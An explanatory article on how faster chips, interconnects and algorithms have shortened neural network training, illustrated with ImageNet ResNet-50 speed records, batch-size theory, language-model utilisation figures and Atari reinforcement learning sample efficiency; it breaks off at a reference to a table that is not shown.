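# How faster computing and better algorithms have sped up machine learning, and what that has done for complex goals

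## What sets the speed of learning, and what makes a goal complex

In machine learning, a branch of computer science, a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples or experience, whereas older programs followed rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Most current systems are neural networks. Training one can take seconds on a single chip or months on many thousands, and the wait affects the result. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) observed in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* that on many important problems the best models were still improving when training stopped, because practitioners could not wait longer. Faster chips, faster links between chips and better algorithms have all shortened the wait since then. Developers have used some of the saved time to finish sooner and some to attempt harder goals.

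### Prediction, error, gradient, update

A neural network is a large formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes layers of connected nodes in which each weight sets the strength of one connection, and a training procedure that changes the weights when the network makes mistakes. The network predicts an answer for an example, and a loss function turns the gap between the prediction and the right answer into one number, the error. The training program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how steeply the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The program then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

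For example, a simple network might multiply its input by a single weight, which starts at 2. For an input of 3 it predicts 6, but the right answer is 9. The squared error is 9 and its gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. The gradient is negative, so a slightly larger weight would reduce the error. The learning rate scales the size of the change, so a rate of 0.01 raises the weight by 0.18, to 2.18. The prediction becomes 6.54 and the squared error drops to about 6.05. Large networks adjust billions of weights at once in the same way.

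One example gives a poor estimate of the gradient, so the training program averages the gradient over a batch of examples before it updates the weights. Each update is a training step, and the number of examples in the batch is the batch size. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so steps have to run one after another however many chips are available.

Language models get most of their training by predicting text, in a phase called pretraining. The text itself contains the right answer, which is the next token (a word or a piece of one). In reinforcement learning, the learner isn't given right answers. It acts and receives a reward, and the update makes the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely. The learner therefore has to produce its own training data by making complete attempts, called rollouts, and this can take up most of the hardware. The *Beam Model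 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a reinforcement learning phase of about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most neural network training). The run produced over 100 million rollouts, and for every GPU that updated the weights, between 3.9 and 5.4 others ran the model.

The usual way to use many chips for one training step is to split the batch. Each chip holds a copy of the network and computes the gradient for its share of the examples. The chips then average their gradients so that all copies make the same update. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method on up to 1,536 GPUs to train OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2. Each GPU processed 120 samples of 16 consecutive moments of play, for a total of up to 2,949,120 moments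 per step.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that when chips divide the examples in each training step among themselves, each chip has to receive about two numbers per parameter per step, almost regardless of how many chips take part. Doubling the chips therefore halves the arithmetic each one does but barely changes the amount of data it receives. When a network is too big for one chip, engineers also split the network itself, by layers or within a layer, which requires the chips to pass data to one another during the step as well.

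### Three meanings of "fast"

Someone who calls one learning method faster than another could mean any of three things. Wall-clock time is the time that passes between the start and the end of training. Training compute is the total arithmetic, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on numbers with a decimal point. The third is the amount of experience: how many pictures, games or attempts the learner gets through before it reaches a given performance. A method that needs little experience has high sample efficiency, and a method that needs little compute has high algorithmic efficiency. (Some researchers multiply training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute.)

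These can pull against each other. Shallue and colleagues point out that a larger batch can cut training time even while the learner processes more examples, so long as the number of steps falls. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put a curve to the trade. If S is the number of steps a run takes and E the number of examples, and S_min and E_min are the smallest values that could reach the same performance, then

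(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

A training run that takes 10% more steps than the minimum needs eleven times the minimum number of examples, so it finishes early but wastes most of its compute. At the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save few further steps, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation rests on many unfounded assumptions, but they found that it predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude on image, text and game-playing tasks.

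A learner can also use more compute to get by with less experience, by going over the same experience repeatedly. This makes sense for a robot that breaks when it falls, but not when a simulator can produce new experience with very little compute.

### Two formulas

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks AI models, works out training compute by multiplying chip-time by the chips' peak speed and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Turned round, the same relation gives the time:

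computing time = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

On this formula alone, a million chips would finish almost any training run in no time. But steps have to follow one another, and each takes some time that extra chips cannot remove:

minimum time = training steps × unavoidable time per step

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive a minimum training time from the structure of the neural network. In their simplified model, each block of layers needs four matrix multiplications in a row, two on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. Each multiplication takes at least about 9 microseconds because of delays on the chip and in the links between chips. A network with 100 blocks therefore needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per step, and a million steps take at least an hour, however many chips are used. Training runs at the time of their paper were far from that limit.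 Well before a run reaches it, exchanging data between chips takes up part of the training time, which faster links can reduce but more chips cannot.

A hypothetical training run needs 10^21 FLOP and 10,000 steps. It uses 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation while computing. Exchanging data adds 0.1 seconds to every step.

| Set-up | Computing | Data exchange | Total |
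|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 2,500 s | 1,000 s | 3,500 s |
| 10,000 chips | 250 s | 1,000 s | 1,250 s |
| 10,000 chips, exchange twice as fast | 250 s | 500 s | 750 s |
| 10,000 chips, original exchange, algorithm that halves compute and steps | 125 s | 500 s | 625 s |

Ten times the hardware makes the run only 2.8 times faster, because exchanging data between chips now takes four fifths of the time. A better interconnect (the links between the chips) would then help more than another few thousand chips. Only the better algorithm reduces the figures in both columns.

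The table understates the time needed by assuming that a chip with a tenth of the work still reaches 40% utilisation, when small workloads use chips inefficiently. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports a utilisation of 12.4% for a network of 160 million parameters on four GPUs, because fixed overheads such as synchronisation and data movement took up so much of each short step. But the table overstates the time by adding the two columns, as if the chips sat idle during every exchange. Engineers try to overlap the exchange with computation, and if they did so perfectly, the total would shrink to the larger of the two columns. Published utilisation figures normally include waiting time. Measured that way over the whole invented run, 40% falls to 29% with 1,000 chips and 8% with 10,000.

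The pretraining of Beam, Reflection's language model, is a real example of this arithmetic. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb counts six FLOP per active parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the gradient, which gives a total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The run used 6,144 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, they would have finished in 2.8 days.

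The training run took 21.9 days, though at full utilisation the chips would have needed only 2.8. Average utilisation was 18%, which raises the estimate to about 15.5 days. Only 77% of the elapsed time went on steps that were kept in the finished model, which raises it again to about 20 days, within a tenth of the actual figure. Much of the lost time went on failures. The run had to recover 103 times, and after a typical restart the chips took around an hour to get back near full speed. There was also a communication fault, in which one routine used so much of each chip that the software for exchanging data had no capacity left to run. Replacing that routine cut the time per step by 10%.

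Epoch AI gives 30–50% utilisation as typical for large distributed runs, so Beam's 18% looks poor, but *EngGPT2* (2026) also reports a low average of about 21%, with a peak of 31%. It predicts even lower utilisation after pretraining, when a model has to generate text one token at a time, batches are small and chips synchronise often. Training can still be fast at low utilisation. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) projected a run of 84 days on 3,072 GPUs of that era, at 1.63 × 10^14 FLOP per second each. That comes to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, close to Beam's total. Beam had twice as many chips, and while Beam's steps were running, each chip did about two and a half times as much useful arithmetic per second.

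### What makes a goal complex

Labelling a photograph is a simple goal for a learner because it takes one decision and the feedback is immediate. Games are harder, and Berner and colleagues give figures for how much harder Dota 2 is than the board games that came before it. Two teams of five fight over a map for about 45 minutes, and the program picks an action every fourth frame.

| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 |
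|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a game | 80 | 150 | about 20,000 |
| Options at each action | about 35 | about 250 | 8,000–80,000 |
| Values in one observation | about 1,000 | about 6,000 | about 16,000 |

The top row is the horizon, the number of actions between the start of a task and the reward for its result. (METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the word differently. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time.) A long horizon makes learning harder because it is difficult to tell from a win which of the 20,000 actions earned it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. McCandlish and colleagues expected this problem and the randomness of the environment to make gradients noisier in complex reinforcement learning tasks, and noisier gradients need bigger batches to average out the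 noise. Useful batches ran to tens of thousands of examples for image recognition and millions of moments of play for Dota 2.

When a task has many possible states and actions, the learner is unlikely to have seen its current situation before. Dota 2 also hides most of the map, so a player has to infer what the opponents are doing from limited information, and the opponents adapt. Berner and colleagues had their program play its own latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest, so its opponents changed as it improved.

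The speed of learning also depends on how much time and computing it takes to gather experience. A physical robot gathers experience in real time. Inside a computer, the computing needed varies a great deal. Drawing every frame of Dota 2 as pixels would have multiplied the project's computing needs, so the program read the state of the game as lists of numbers. Beam practised on software tasks, among others, and each attempt that uses tools needs its own disposable computing environment. Reflection spread those environments over more than 20 clusters of machines.

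### When faster learning helps

Speed alone helps least when reward is rare. If a task pays out only after ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a learner that guesses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (4^10 is 1,048,576). A fast simulator can run that many. With twenty choices, the learner succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Running attempts a thousand times faster lets it solve a task of fifteen choices in about the time it previously needed for ten. Until its first success, the learner has nothing to learn from, however fast it can update its weights.

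A complex goal becomes easier to learn when the odds of success on each attempt improve. Suppose a goal takes twenty correct choices, and the learner starts with enough skill, say from pretraining, to get each one right nine times in ten. It then completes all twenty in 12% of attempts. Every batch contains successes, and each doubling of speed doubles the number the learner can study. Smaller rewards along the way have a similar effect. Berner and colleagues wanted a program that wins a game, but they also rewarded it for things like collecting resources, and they judged these extra rewards important to the success of the training. Somebody has to know the game well enough to choose such rewards.

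Faster learning helps a learner achieve a complex goal mainly when it already succeeds occasionally and needs more attempts. Beam's reinforcement learning seems to be such a case. Reflection found that scores kept rising as it used more compute, with no sign of a plateau, though the company was reporting on its own model. Faster learning can also help indirectly. Shorter training runs let researchers test more ideas, as Shallue and colleagues note, and one of those ideas may be the better reward or starting point that the task was missing.

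Faster computing does not necessarily shorten training. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, as developers bought far more chips, used better ones and trained for longer. Chip performance per dollar has risen by only 49% a year since 2023, so better chips explain only part of the growth.

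## Image recognition, from days to minutes

For most of the 2010s, researchers compared image recognition systems on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The standard version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 for testing. Top-1 error is the share of test images for which a network's best guess is wrong. Top-5 error is the share for which all five of its best guesses are wrong.

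In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the yearly ImageNet competition with AlexNet, an eight-layer neural network. According to *Resource-Efficient Neural Networks for Embedded Systems* (2020), its top-5 error was 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than that of the runner-up, which relied on hand-crafted techniques. AlexNet had two parallel paths so that the two GPUs available could share the training. Erdil and Besiroglu put the training compute at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022).

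### From 29 hours to one

Later comparisons of training speed mostly used ResNet-50, a deeper network with about 25 million weights. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) started from a set-up that took 29 hours on 8 GPUs, or nearly ten days of work for a single GPU. Each GPU handled 32 images at a time, for a batch of 256. Moving to 256 GPUs, still with 32 images on each, raised the batch to 8,192 images and cut training time to one hour.

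Both runs made 90 passes (epochs) through the training set, so the amount of arithmetic was the same. The number of steps fell from about 450,000 to about 14,000, and each step took roughly a quarter of a second in both runs.

With 32 times fewer steps, the weights have to move further in each one. Goyal and colleagues scaled the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which raised it from 0.1 to 3.2. This might work because, if the weights barely change over 32 small steps, the 32 gradients are nearly the ones the network would have produced at the starting point. One step over all 8,192 images, at 32 times the learning rate, then ends up in about the same place. Leaving the rate at 0.1 gave a top-1 error of 41.67%, and multiplying the rate by the square root of 32 gave 26.22%.

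The assumption fails early in training, when the weights change quickly, so Goyal and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs, which they called warm-up. The top-1 error was 24.84% without warm-up and 23.74% with it. The 8-GPU run had an error of 23.60%, and the difference between 23.74% and 23.60% is about as large as the random variation between runs. Holding the rate at 0.1 for five epochs and then jumping to 3.2 gave a higher error than no warm-up.

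The GPUs exchanged their gradients through an operation called all-reduce, which gives each GPU the sum of them all. For ResNet-50, each server sent and received about 200 megabytes per step. Goyal and colleagues overlapped most of this traffic with computation. As soon as the gradient for one layer was ready, the servers began to exchange it while the GPUs worked on the next layer. The exchange needed about 15 gigabits per second, and the servers' Ethernet links could carry 50.

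They also changed the route the data took. Passing data around a ring of 32 servers takes 62 rounds. Swapping data in pairs takes only 10. In each round, servers swap half as much data as before with a more distant partner, then they repeat the steps in reverse. This made the exchange three times faster, and the whole system kept about 90% of the ideal speed-up.

### From an hour to about a minute

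The recipe worked only up to a certain batch size. With 16,384 images per batch, the error rose to 24.79%, and above 65,536, training diverged and the network failed to learn. The limit hardly changed when Goyal and colleagues tried a training set five times larger.

Akiba and Suzuki (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, cut training time to 15 minutes with a different warm-up and batches of about 32,000 images, but lost more than a percentage point of accuracy. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017) reports a run on TPUs, Google's training chips, that began with batches of 8,192, switched to 16,384 after 30 epochs, and kept accuracy at 76.1%. Using the larger batch from the start cut the time to 22 minutes but lowered accuracy to 75.0%. Two years later, Yamazaki, Kasagi and colleagues (2019), in *Yet Another Accelerated SGD*, reduced training time to 74.7 seconds.

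| ResNet-50 run | Chips | Time | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, starting point | 8 GPUs | 29 hours | 76.4% |
| Goyal and colleagues, large batch | 256 GPUs | 1 hour | 76.3% |
| *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* | 256, then 512 TPU cores | under 30 minutes | 76.1% |
| Akiba and Suzuki | 1,024 GPUs | 15 minutes | 74.9% |
| Yamazaki and colleagues | 2,048 GPUs | 74.7 seconds | 75.1% |

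The two fastest runs in the table produced slightly worse networks, so their times aren't quite comparable with the rest. A step still took about a quarter of a second in the 15-minute run, so nearly all the speedup from 29 hours to 15 minutes came from taking fewer steps.

To cut training time much further, engineers also had to shorten each step, with faster chips and more efficient data exchange. *Optimizing Network Performance for Distributed DNN Training on GPU Clusters* (2019) reports training ResNet-50 in 7.3 minutes on 512 GPUs. An earlier team had needed 8.7 minutes on twice as many GPUs of an older generation. The same system trained AlexNet in 2.6 minutes, and in 1.5 minutes when the GPUs exchanged only part of their gradients.

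### How much the algorithms saved

Warm-up and the learning-rate rule made it possible to use more chips at once, but they didn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much other advances had reduced it. They trained later networks to AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1% and counted the FLOP each one needed. By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the old trend in chip efficiency, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

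EfficientNet used half as much arithmetic per epoch as AlexNet and needed 22 times fewer epochs, about four instead of 90. Hernandez and Brown credit several inventions, including batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to keep training stable, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers.

The factor of 44 depends partly on how it was measured. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 epochs, and if its designers had stopped there, the same method would have given a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule of the newer networks, which often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold. They still consider their figure an underestimate of overall progress, because it starts with AlexNet and so leaves out the compute that earlier methods would have needed to match it.

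Erdil and Besiroglu trained nothing. They collected published ImageNet results and fitted a formula for accuracy that depends on training compute, the number of training images and the year. The part for effective compute is

constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

A network published one year later scores 0.159 higher on this scale. An older network would need about 2.8 times the compute for the same increase. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many resampled versions of the data and estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

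Halving every nine months for seven years gives a factor of about 650, far more than 44. The choice of accuracy target may explain part of the gap. Old networks compare well with newer ones at a low target, because they need only a little extra compute to reach it, but they can need very large amounts to reach a high one. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the halving time is 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60% and less than one month for 88%. But AlexNet's accuracy is near the bottom of that range, where the model still gives a halving time of under eight months, so the target can't explain all of the gap.

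The two studies also counted different networks. Hernandez and Brown trained a modern version of AlexNet with better starting weights than the original, which makes later progress look smaller. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded such re-implementations, as well as networks designed by automated search, such as EfficientNet.

Their wide interval includes 16 months, so the results don't contradict each other. The 44-fold fall is the firmer finding, because it comes from actual training runs, but it covers a single easy target. Erdil and Besiroglu cover harder targets with a small dataset and an assumed constant rate of progress. They attribute between 25% and 70% of the improvement between well-known networks to algorithms, and find no clear sign that newer algorithms needed fewer distinct images. (EfficientNet's saving in epochs was a saving in passes over the same images.)

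### Why larger batches stop helping

McCandlish and colleagues compare the noise in a batch's gradient with the size of the true gradient, the average over all possible examples. In its simplified form, their gradient noise scale is

noise scale = sum of the variances of the gradient's components across examples / squared length of the true gradient

If single examples produce very different gradients, the noise scale is large and averaging over many of them pays off. With the best learning rate for each batch size, the theory gives

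improvement per step = largest possible improvement / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

If the noise scale is 1,000, a step with a batch of 100 achieves 9% of the largest possible improvement, and one with a batch of 200 achieves 17%, so doubling the work nearly doubles the progress. A batch of 10,000 already achieves 91%, and doubling it adds only 4 percentage points. The transition between these two patterns comes when the batch size equals the noise scale and a step achieves half of the largest possible improvement.

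Over a whole run, this creates a trade-off between steps and examples, which defines the critical batch size. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, McCandlish and colleagues measured a critical batch size of about 15,000 images. At that size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. At 30,000 images, it needs 1.5 times the minimum steps and three times the minimum examples. Doubling the chips to handle the larger batch therefore cuts the steps by a quarter but raises the total arithmetic by half.

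The critical batch size depends on the training techniques as well as the goal. Other teams had used batches of 64,000 on ImageNet without losing efficiency, using newer techniques that McCandlish and colleagues left out. The critical batch size also changes during training. As a network improves, the true gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so the noise scale grows. On ImageNet, the noise scale ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 in the main phase of training and rose to hundreds of thousands or even millions near the end. That would explain why raising the batch size partway through training preserved accuracy, whereas starting with the larger batch did not.

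Shallue and colleagues trained 168,160 networks across 35 combinations of network, dataset and training algorithm to measure how batch size affects the number of training steps needed. They searched for the best learning rate separately at each batch size. Every combination showed the same pattern. While batches are small, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps, which they call perfect scaling. Further increases bring diminishing returns, until larger batches save no steps at all, a regime they call maximal data parallelism.

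The batch size at which the curve bends depends on the network and the training algorithm. ResNet-50 could use much larger batches than VGG-11, which has no batch normalisation or residual connections. Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, extended the range of perfect scaling. Goyal and colleagues' linear learning-rate rule often failed, and in some cases the best effective learning rate fell as the batch grew. The rule is better understood as a recipe that suited ResNet-50 up to a certain batch size. Shallue and colleagues also note that Goyal's team kept to 90 epochs throughout and never looked for the fewest steps that would reach the same accuracy.

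### The same limit in language models

Researchers have since measured the limit for pretraining, where they count batches in tokens. McCandlish and colleagues had found, with small language models, that the noise scale depended on the error and hardly on network size. Work on larger models suggests the same. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) concludes that the number of steps needed to reach a given loss at a given batch size hardly changes with model size, but does change with the amount of training text. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, saw a similar trend in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

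*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024, in which D is the total number of training tokens:

critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

This gives about 390,000 tokens per batch for a run on 1 billion tokens, and 4.1 million for a run on 152 billion. The runs then take about 2,600 and 37,000 steps. With a hundred times more text, batches can be about nine times larger, but the run still needs about eleven times as many sequential steps.

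The exact numbers are uncertain. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes runs on 10.4 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a batch size limit of about 1.2 million tokens. The final loss barely changed between batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens. The training algorithm may explain why this result differs from the formula, given how much it mattered in Shallue and colleagues' experiments. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size, which concerns efficiency, from the batch size that gives the best final model, and says that the cost of experiments has held back research on the best final model's batch size.

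Increasing the batch size during training works for language models too. Merrill and colleagues started with small batches and enlarged them as the critical batch size rose. Their 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps.

### A cheap goal and the steps that remain

ImageNet's goal stayed the same while chips and algorithms improved, so reaching it now takes very little time or money. One of the GPUs that trained Beam, at 40% utilisation, could perform AlexNet's training computation in under nine minutes. With the 44-fold saving from better algorithms, it would need about 12 seconds, though such a small network would probably use the chip less efficiently. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants in the DAWNBench competition cut the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60. Meanwhile, developers put far more compute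 into other goals, and the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018.

Adding chips can do little to shorten a ResNet-50 run that already takes about a minute. Even with batches of 65,536 images, 90 epochs take about 1,760 sequential steps, so a run of 74.7 seconds would average 42 milliseconds per step. Much larger batches would exceed the critical size, beyond which increasing the batch saves few steps. Any large further saving has to come from faster steps or from algorithms that need fewer passes through the data, such as EfficientNet, which matched AlexNet after four passes.

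## Atari games and the amount of play needed to learn them

In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The program receives the pixels on the screen and chooses joystick actions, and the points it scores are its reward. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, describes the usual set-up. The console draws 60 frames a second, and researchers often shrink each one to 84 × 84 grey pixels. The joystick allows up to 18 inputs. The program normally receives several frames together, because a single frame can leave out vital information. In Space Invaders, for example, enemy shots sometimes vanish for several frames.

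An ImageNet photograph comes with the right answer, but an Atari learner has to find out by playing which actions pay.

Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

score = (learner's points − random player's points) / (human's points − random player's points)

The human figure comes from professional game testers who had practised each game for about two hours. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and a tester earned 30.5. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, a program that earns 414.1 points scores 1,432%. A few results like that can dominate the mean over all games, so many researchers prefer the median. However, a learner can fail completely at the hardest games without lowering the median.

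A score of 100% is also a fairly low bar. The median human world record is 4,400% on this scale, and Fan (2021) argues in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* that it is misleading to call a program superhuman for beating the testers.

### DQN and its 38 days of play

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind reported results on 49 games for DQN, short for deep Q-network. For each joystick action, the network estimates how much reward will follow, counting later rewards a little less than immediate ones. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each action, training moves the estimate towards a target:

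target = reward + discount × highest estimate in the next position

Suppose an action brings no reward, the discount is 0.99 and the highest estimate in the next position is 10. The target is then 9.9, so if the network had estimated 8, the update raises its estimate toward 9.9. Over many updates, the value of a point spreads back from the moment of scoring to the actions that led to it. DQN also stored past play in a replay buffer and trained on random samples from it, so one moment of play could be used in several updates.

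DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, which Fan converts to 38.5 days of play at normal speed. The training took 9.5 days.

### More play in less time

A3C, from 2016, ran several copies of a game at once on the cores of one processor, and all of them contributed updates to a shared network. Ape-X and R2D2, both from 2018, used hundreds of processor cores to play and a single GPU to learn from what the players sent back. R2D2's network also had a memory that carried information from one moment to the next. MuZero, from 2019, used tens of TPUs. Dorner collected the training times:

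| Learner | Frames per game | Equivalent play at normal speed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 38.5 days | 9.5 days |
| Ape-X | 22.8 billion | 12 years | 5 days |
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 20 years | 5 days |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 11 years | 12 hours |

MuZero processed frames 1,900 times as fast as DQN, but training time fell by a factor of only 19 because developers used most of the extra speed to train on more play. Agent57, from 2020, trained on the most play, with 90 billion frames by Dorner's count and 100 billion by Fan's, or roughly 50 years per game. The largest amount of play in published results had doubled about every seven months since DQN.

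Dorner estimated the effect of extra play by comparing how quickly the best median score rose with and without a limit on the number of frames. The score doubled about every 12 months with no limit and about every 23 months with a limit of 200 million frames. Dorner interprets this to mean that roughly half of the progress came from more play and the rest from better algorithms and more compute, though the trend lines are based on few results. More play would probably have done little for DQN itself. Training it on 20 billion frames at its original speed would have taken 950 days, and it is unclear from its training curve whether the score would have risen at all.

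All these learners played through an emulator that ran on ordinary processors. When the network trains on a GPU, data has to keep moving between the two kinds of chip, which slows training. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) avoided this by rewriting more than 45 games to run on the GPU itself, as robotics researchers had already done with simulated robots. Thousands of copies of a game can then run on the same chip as the network that plays them. The 15 games they tested ran at a million steps per second or more on one GPU, while the fastest conventional emulator reached 360,000 on a machine with 128 processor cores.

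With this set-up, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, can train on pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour. With a list of the objects on the screen instead of pixels, it takes less than 17 minutes. At a million steps per second, running the games alone would take under two minutes, so most of the hour is presumably spent running and updating the network.

The rewritten games aren't exact copies, but PPO's learning curves on them look much like those on the originals. Delfosse and colleagues used the speed to run tests that would previously have taken days. They trained players on the normal games and then tested them on changed versions, for example with different pictures for the objects or an easier task. Scores mostly fell, even on the easier versions, which suggests the players had learned shortcuts that worked only in the unchanged games.

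### Learning from two hours of play

A physical robot can't practise a thousand times faster than real time, so other researchers tried to reduce the amount of play needed. Rainbow, from 2017, combined several improvements to DQN. One corrected DQN's tendency to overestimate rewards, and another had the network predict the range of likely outcomes instead of their average.

Two teams later retuned Rainbow to update its network more often per frame of play. According to Dorner, this improved its sample efficiency more than tenfold when play was limited, and one of the teams used 32 times as much compute per frame. With a tenth as much play, total compute would still be about three times as high.

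Researchers usually test such learners on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows 100,000 actions in each. Each action lasts four frames, so a learner gets 400,000 frames, just under two hours of play. DQN had 500 times as much. Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2019 with SimPLe, which learned to predict the next frames of a game and trained its player on those predictions. SimPLe reached a median of 14.4%. A retuned Rainbow without a learned model reached 20.4%, and some researchers began to doubt that learned models reduced the amount of play needed when the input was images.

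*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which made the best case for using models because it was the first learner to pass the testers' median with this amount of play.

| Learner | Plays or plans with a learned model | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | yes | 14.4% | 44.3% |
| Retuned Rainbow (2020) | no | 20.4% | 26.4% |
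| MuZero, limited to 100,000 actions | yes | 22.7% | 56.2% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | yes | 109.0% | 194.3% |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | yes | 49.0% | 112.0% |
| BBF (2023) | no | 91.7% | 224.7% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | yes | 128.6% | 242.8% |

### How a learned model replaces play

*Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which one network learns from real play to predict the next position, the reward and whether the game ends after each action. The network can generate long stretches of imaginary play by feeding each prediction back in, and the player trains on those. Small errors add up as a stretch gets longer, so the imagined games have to be short.

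EfficientZero uses its model to look ahead, a method from MuZero. One network compresses recent frames into a block of numbers, called a state, that represents the position. Another predicts the next state and the reward from a state and an action. Other networks estimate which actions look promising and how much reward will follow from a state.

Before each real action, EfficientZero runs 50 simulations. Each one starts from the current state and follows actions that look good or that earlier simulations have rarely tried, until it reaches a new state. The program then uses the estimated value of that state to update its estimates for every action on the path. It picks its real action according to how often the simulations chose each option, and it trains its network to make the same choices without a search. The simulations let EfficientZero compare dozens of continuations without playing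 extra frames, whereas DQN has to try an action in the game to find out where it leads.

MuZero also had such a model, but the model learned too little about the games from two hours of rewards. Ye and colleagues added a check that requires each predicted next state to resemble the state that the network computes from the real next frame. A state contains at least a few hundred numbers and a reward only one, so the model now learns much more from each step of play. Without this check, the median falls from 109.0% to 34.0%.

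EfficientZero also changes how the model predicts rewards. In Pong, it's easy to see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball but hard to say in which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward over several steps. Without this change, the median is 55.2%. EfficientZero also adjusts for old games in the replay buffer, which a weaker version of the player produced. The older the game, the fewer of its recorded rewards EfficientZero uses, and it estimates the rest with a new search. Without this adjustment, the median falls to 83.6%.

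EfficientZero uses a lot of compute. It made 120,000 updates with 256 positions each, so it went over each of its 100,000 real steps about 300 times. For 99% of those positions, it repeated the search with a recent version of its network. At 50 simulations per search, this implies at least 1.5 billion imagined steps, or around 15,000 for every real one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, reduced the number of simulations with a search that samples a few actions and repeatedly discards the weaker ones. BBF gets close without a model, but Wang and colleagues note that it has a larger network than theirs and makes more updates for each step of play. It also periodically resets parts of its network and changes its settings during training.

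EfficientZero V2 still held the record in mid-2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) saves storage by using one model for all 26 games, which takes up half as much space as 26 separate models, and reports an overall score of 110.4%. Training on the two hours of play from each game took about 3.5 hours. PPO on the GPU-based games runs hundreds of times as many steps in less than a third of that training time, so someone with a fast simulator has little reason to limit the amount of play.

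### How quickly sample efficiency improved

Dorner measured progress by fixing a score and counting the frames that successive algorithms needed to reach it:

sample efficiency = 1 / frames needed to reach the score

Dorner measured efficiency by the number of frames an algorithm needs to reach a given score. Halving the frames clearly doubles the efficiency, while it is hard to say whether a learner with twice the points is twice as good. Dorner ran no new training and instead used published training curves for 13 algorithms, taking the median over 57 Atari games as the score. For each publication date, Dorner recorded the fewest frames any algorithm had needed so far, then fitted an exponential curve to those records.

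The targets were the scores of four algorithms: DQN, two refinements of it called DDQN and Dueling DQN, and C51, which predicts a range of outcomes. The table gives the doubling time of sample efficiency for each target, along with two of the alternative fits Dorner tried.

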